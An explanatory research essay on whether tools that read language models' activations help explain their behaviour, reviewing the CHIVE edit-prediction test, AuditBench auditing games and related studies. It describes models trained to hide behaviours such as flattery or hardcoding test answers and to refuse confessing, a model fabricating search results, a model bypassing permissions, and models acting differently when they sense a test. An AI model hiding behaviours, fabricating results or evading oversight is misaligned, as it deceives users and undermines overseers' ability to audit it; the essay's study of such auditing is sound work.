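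The concepts were also partly familiar, often combining known ideas in ways that break the usual principles of good play. In one position, most players would attack the weakened enemy king with a rook, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) roughly describe this concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and say that such labels oversimplify. Yet the grandmasters could discuss AlphaZero's plans in ordinary chess terms.

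AlphaZero also shares many concepts with people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it never saw a human game. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share even more. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between models' concepts and people's to widen again as models surpass people at more tasks. The third premise is therefore plausible, but the chess evidence mainly supports a weaker version, in which people know the parts of a concept but haven't combined them the way the model does.

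### Words, ideas and tests

An explainer might depend on a model's internals for vocabulary, hypotheses or verification. Without the internals, the explainer might lack the words to state what matters, be unable to think of the right cause to test, or be unable to find out whether a suggested cause is correct.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machines' concepts. They partly concede the objection that a longer description in existing words would do, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

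This is a good reason to coin words for recurring patterns. It matters less when explaining a single decision, because the explainer can show the original prompt, the edited one and how the answers differ. Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero's activations but didn't need new words to teach them. They used example positions and AlphaZero's preferred continuations.

New words may be more useful for controlling models. Hewitt and colleagues trained embeddings for new words, including one for responses of a requested length and one for responses the model itself rates as good, and left the rest of the model unchanged. People can use these words in prompts, but adding them requires access to the model's internals.

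Coming up with hypotheses is a more serious problem than finding words for them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating harmful actions by AI agents, warns that a model's motives may include concepts alien to humans. Its example is Claude Opus 4.5, which made up search results because it took planted text for an attack. Anyone could have understood this explanation, since "attack" is an ordinary word, but it was difficult to think of.

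An explanation is easiest to verify when the explainer can change the suspected cause and run the model again. When no one can do this, the model's internals become more important, and researchers need to know how far they can trust their readings of them. One way to find out is to test the tools used to read internals on questions that can also be answered by querying the model.

### Predicting the effect of an edit from activations

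Karvonen and colleagues did this with CHIVE's yes-or-no questions about whether a prompt edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the change measured in experiments was at least 50 points and "no" if it was at most 15.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the answer is "yes". It can't edit the prompt or run the model. In the baseline condition it has only the conversation. In the other conditions it can also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

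- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a part of the conversation and asks a question in ordinary language.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a single token. The predictor can choose up to 32 tokens per call.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens per call, with a short description of every feature.

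The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier studies of models with hidden behaviours. The table shows how well three predictors ranked the edits that mattered above those that didn't, on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
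|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, the other model the researchers studied.

The researchers tried to overturn this result in several ways, but none produced a benefit. They allowed between 2 and 10 calls and between 16 and 64 tokens per call, and Opus's score never rose by more than 0.004. For short conversations, they supplied the natural-language autoencoder's description of every token. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool. They also removed the filters on the questions, which left 4,433 questions for Gemma, and repeated the test with Qwen3-8B reasoning before it answered.

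The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually to "no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the rest.

The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for 479 edits that mattered, and found an explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only 3 (0.6%). Checking every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. They didn't make the same count for the other two tools.

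Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered but also for 30% of those that didn't. They barely improved predictions over using the conversation alone.

Some outputs were misleading. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default setting wouldn't matter, but the change eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the predictor had noticed where the name came from.

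Despite these results, the activations may still contain the missing information. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that better tools might extract it, or that finding causes might require studying the model's weights and the computations that connect its activations. Nobody knows the highest possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. But the results are a good reason not to accept a causal explanation just because one of these tools produced it.

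### Models trained to hide a behaviour

Tools that read activations have done better in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and investigators try to find it.

Some of the largest benefits of looking inside a model appear in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025). They studied 33 models with extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first few tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it to the trained model's activations while the model wrote. When they added the difference to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote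 about tripling the risk to make returns.

An investigator agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. The best agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On the details of the training, the agent with the results did well for 30% of the models and the agent without them for 1%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test because its models also learned not to confess. The researchers gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to reveal it, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned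 each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Five tools that read or changed activations raised its average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by nearly 4 points.

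The best tools didn't use activations. In one, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued each as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This tool raised overall success to 58.0%.

One behaviour the agent looked for in *AuditBench* was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. Among the easier models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it also succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that only queried the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe the benefit of activation tools in auditing games as clear, but in *AuditBench* the benefit depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model.

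They attribute the difference from their own results to where the cause lies. Narrow training leaves traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the current prompt. For example, researchers have trained models to keep a secret word in a guessing game. An investigator can often find the word by looking for concepts that are active just before the model answers but appear nowhere in the conversation. But in the randomNum case, the cause was the names max and min, which anyone could see in the prompt.

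Minder and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. When they mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the traces became so weak that their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace.

But the two kinds of study also involve different tasks. In an auditing game, the investigator tries to find a model's hidden behaviour and can test ideas by querying the model. In CHIVE's test, the predictor already knows the behaviour and has to work out what causes it, without querying the model. Running CHIVE's kind of test on models with hidden behaviours would help to show which difference matters more.

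### Could someone have guessed the cause?

One defence of activation tools is that they only need to suggest causes, which researchers can then test in other ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a similar case for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools were needed even to suggest causes. They took four published cases in which the developers of natural-language autoencoders had used them to explain a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training predated the publication, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

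| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result and reports the right one | The model had worked out the answer itself | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had a rhyme in mind before starting the second line | 8/10 | 10/10 |
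| Keeps giving a wrong answer although its reasoning reaches the right one | It had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10/10 | 10/10 |

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could find an approximately correct cause for most unexpected behaviours within 10 to 100 guesses. Four cases are too few to establish this. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have influenced the details they included. Some correct guesses are also hard to confirm from outside. For example, an outsider could guess that faulty training data caused the Russian answers, but couldn't inspect the data.

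Sheshadri and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite, that checking a hypothesis is easy and finding the right one is hard. In one of their models, the hidden behaviour was to write code that merely stored the answers to a programming problem's tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

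The two conclusions are compatible, because these agents weren't told which behaviour to look for. An investigator with a specific strange response to explain has far fewer possibilities to consider. Karvonen and colleagues accept that activation tools may be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations or for finding what is odd about a specially trained model. When the question is why a model gave a particular answer, it takes less effort to start by asking a strong model for guesses.

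### Changing activations instead of reading them

CHIVE's test also excluded some of the strongest uses of a model's internals, so its null result does not apply to them. Researchers can change activations as well as read them, for example by adding a concept's direction (steering) or by copying activations from one run into another. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out these methods because changing the relevant activation comes close to running the experiment that the predictor has to predict.

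Such interventions can show that a model uses a concept instead of just containing information about it. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the direction for a known chess concept, AlphaZero solved more puzzles that required that concept, and the most accurate directions helped most.

An intervention can also produce misleading behaviour. In *AuditBench*, steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models' outputs often described faults the models didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Changing activations, like rewriting a prompt, can alter more than the intended concept, so it needs similar checks.

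Interventions on activations could be most useful when researchers can't edit the prompt to change only the factor they want to test. Suppose they suspect that an agent behaved well only because it realised it was in a test, although it never said so. They can't simply delete this realisation from the prompt, because it may depend on many small signs that the situation is artificial, and making the situation more realistic would also change the task.

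Anthropic often uses activation tools for questions like this in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Karvonen and colleagues say in a post about their study that these reports often describe what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This description is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it considered this illegitimate. That condition is a claim about behaviour, although the description itself sounds like a claim about an internal state, which an outsider couldn't check.

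They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and testing them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the conversation alone. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much the tools added.

CHIVE's test may underestimate the tools, because many of its behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, and a model might represent something like deceiving a grader more distinctly. But the tools still failed on simple causes that researchers can check, which is a reason to doubt them on more complicated causes, where nobody can check the answer.

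### If the reasoning stops being readable

Investigators now get many of their ideas from models' written reasoning, as they did with Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that this makes readable reasoning important even if developers have other ways to monitor a model. Suppose a monitor could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about why an agent acted. An investigator would still have to think of the right question, and the agent's reasoning often suggests it.

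A model's written reasoning can also leave out the cause of its choice. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to pick two and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30. Readable reasoning is also not essential for explaining simple behaviour, since CHIVE found thousands of causes in their main experiments, where the models wrote no reasoning before answering.

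Future models may write less of their reasoning in words, or do more of it in their activations. Investigators would then need another source of ideas for explanations, and a model's internals are an obvious place to look. Losing the written reasoning would matter more in long agent runs, where an action may depend on something the agent concluded many steps earlier.

Researchers could test now how well activation tools would replace an agent's readable reasoning. They could take incidents whose causes have already been established by experiment and give new investigators the record of the agent's actions without its written reasoning. Some of the investigators would also get activation tools. If both groups found the causes equally often, the tools would be a poor replacement for readable reasoning.
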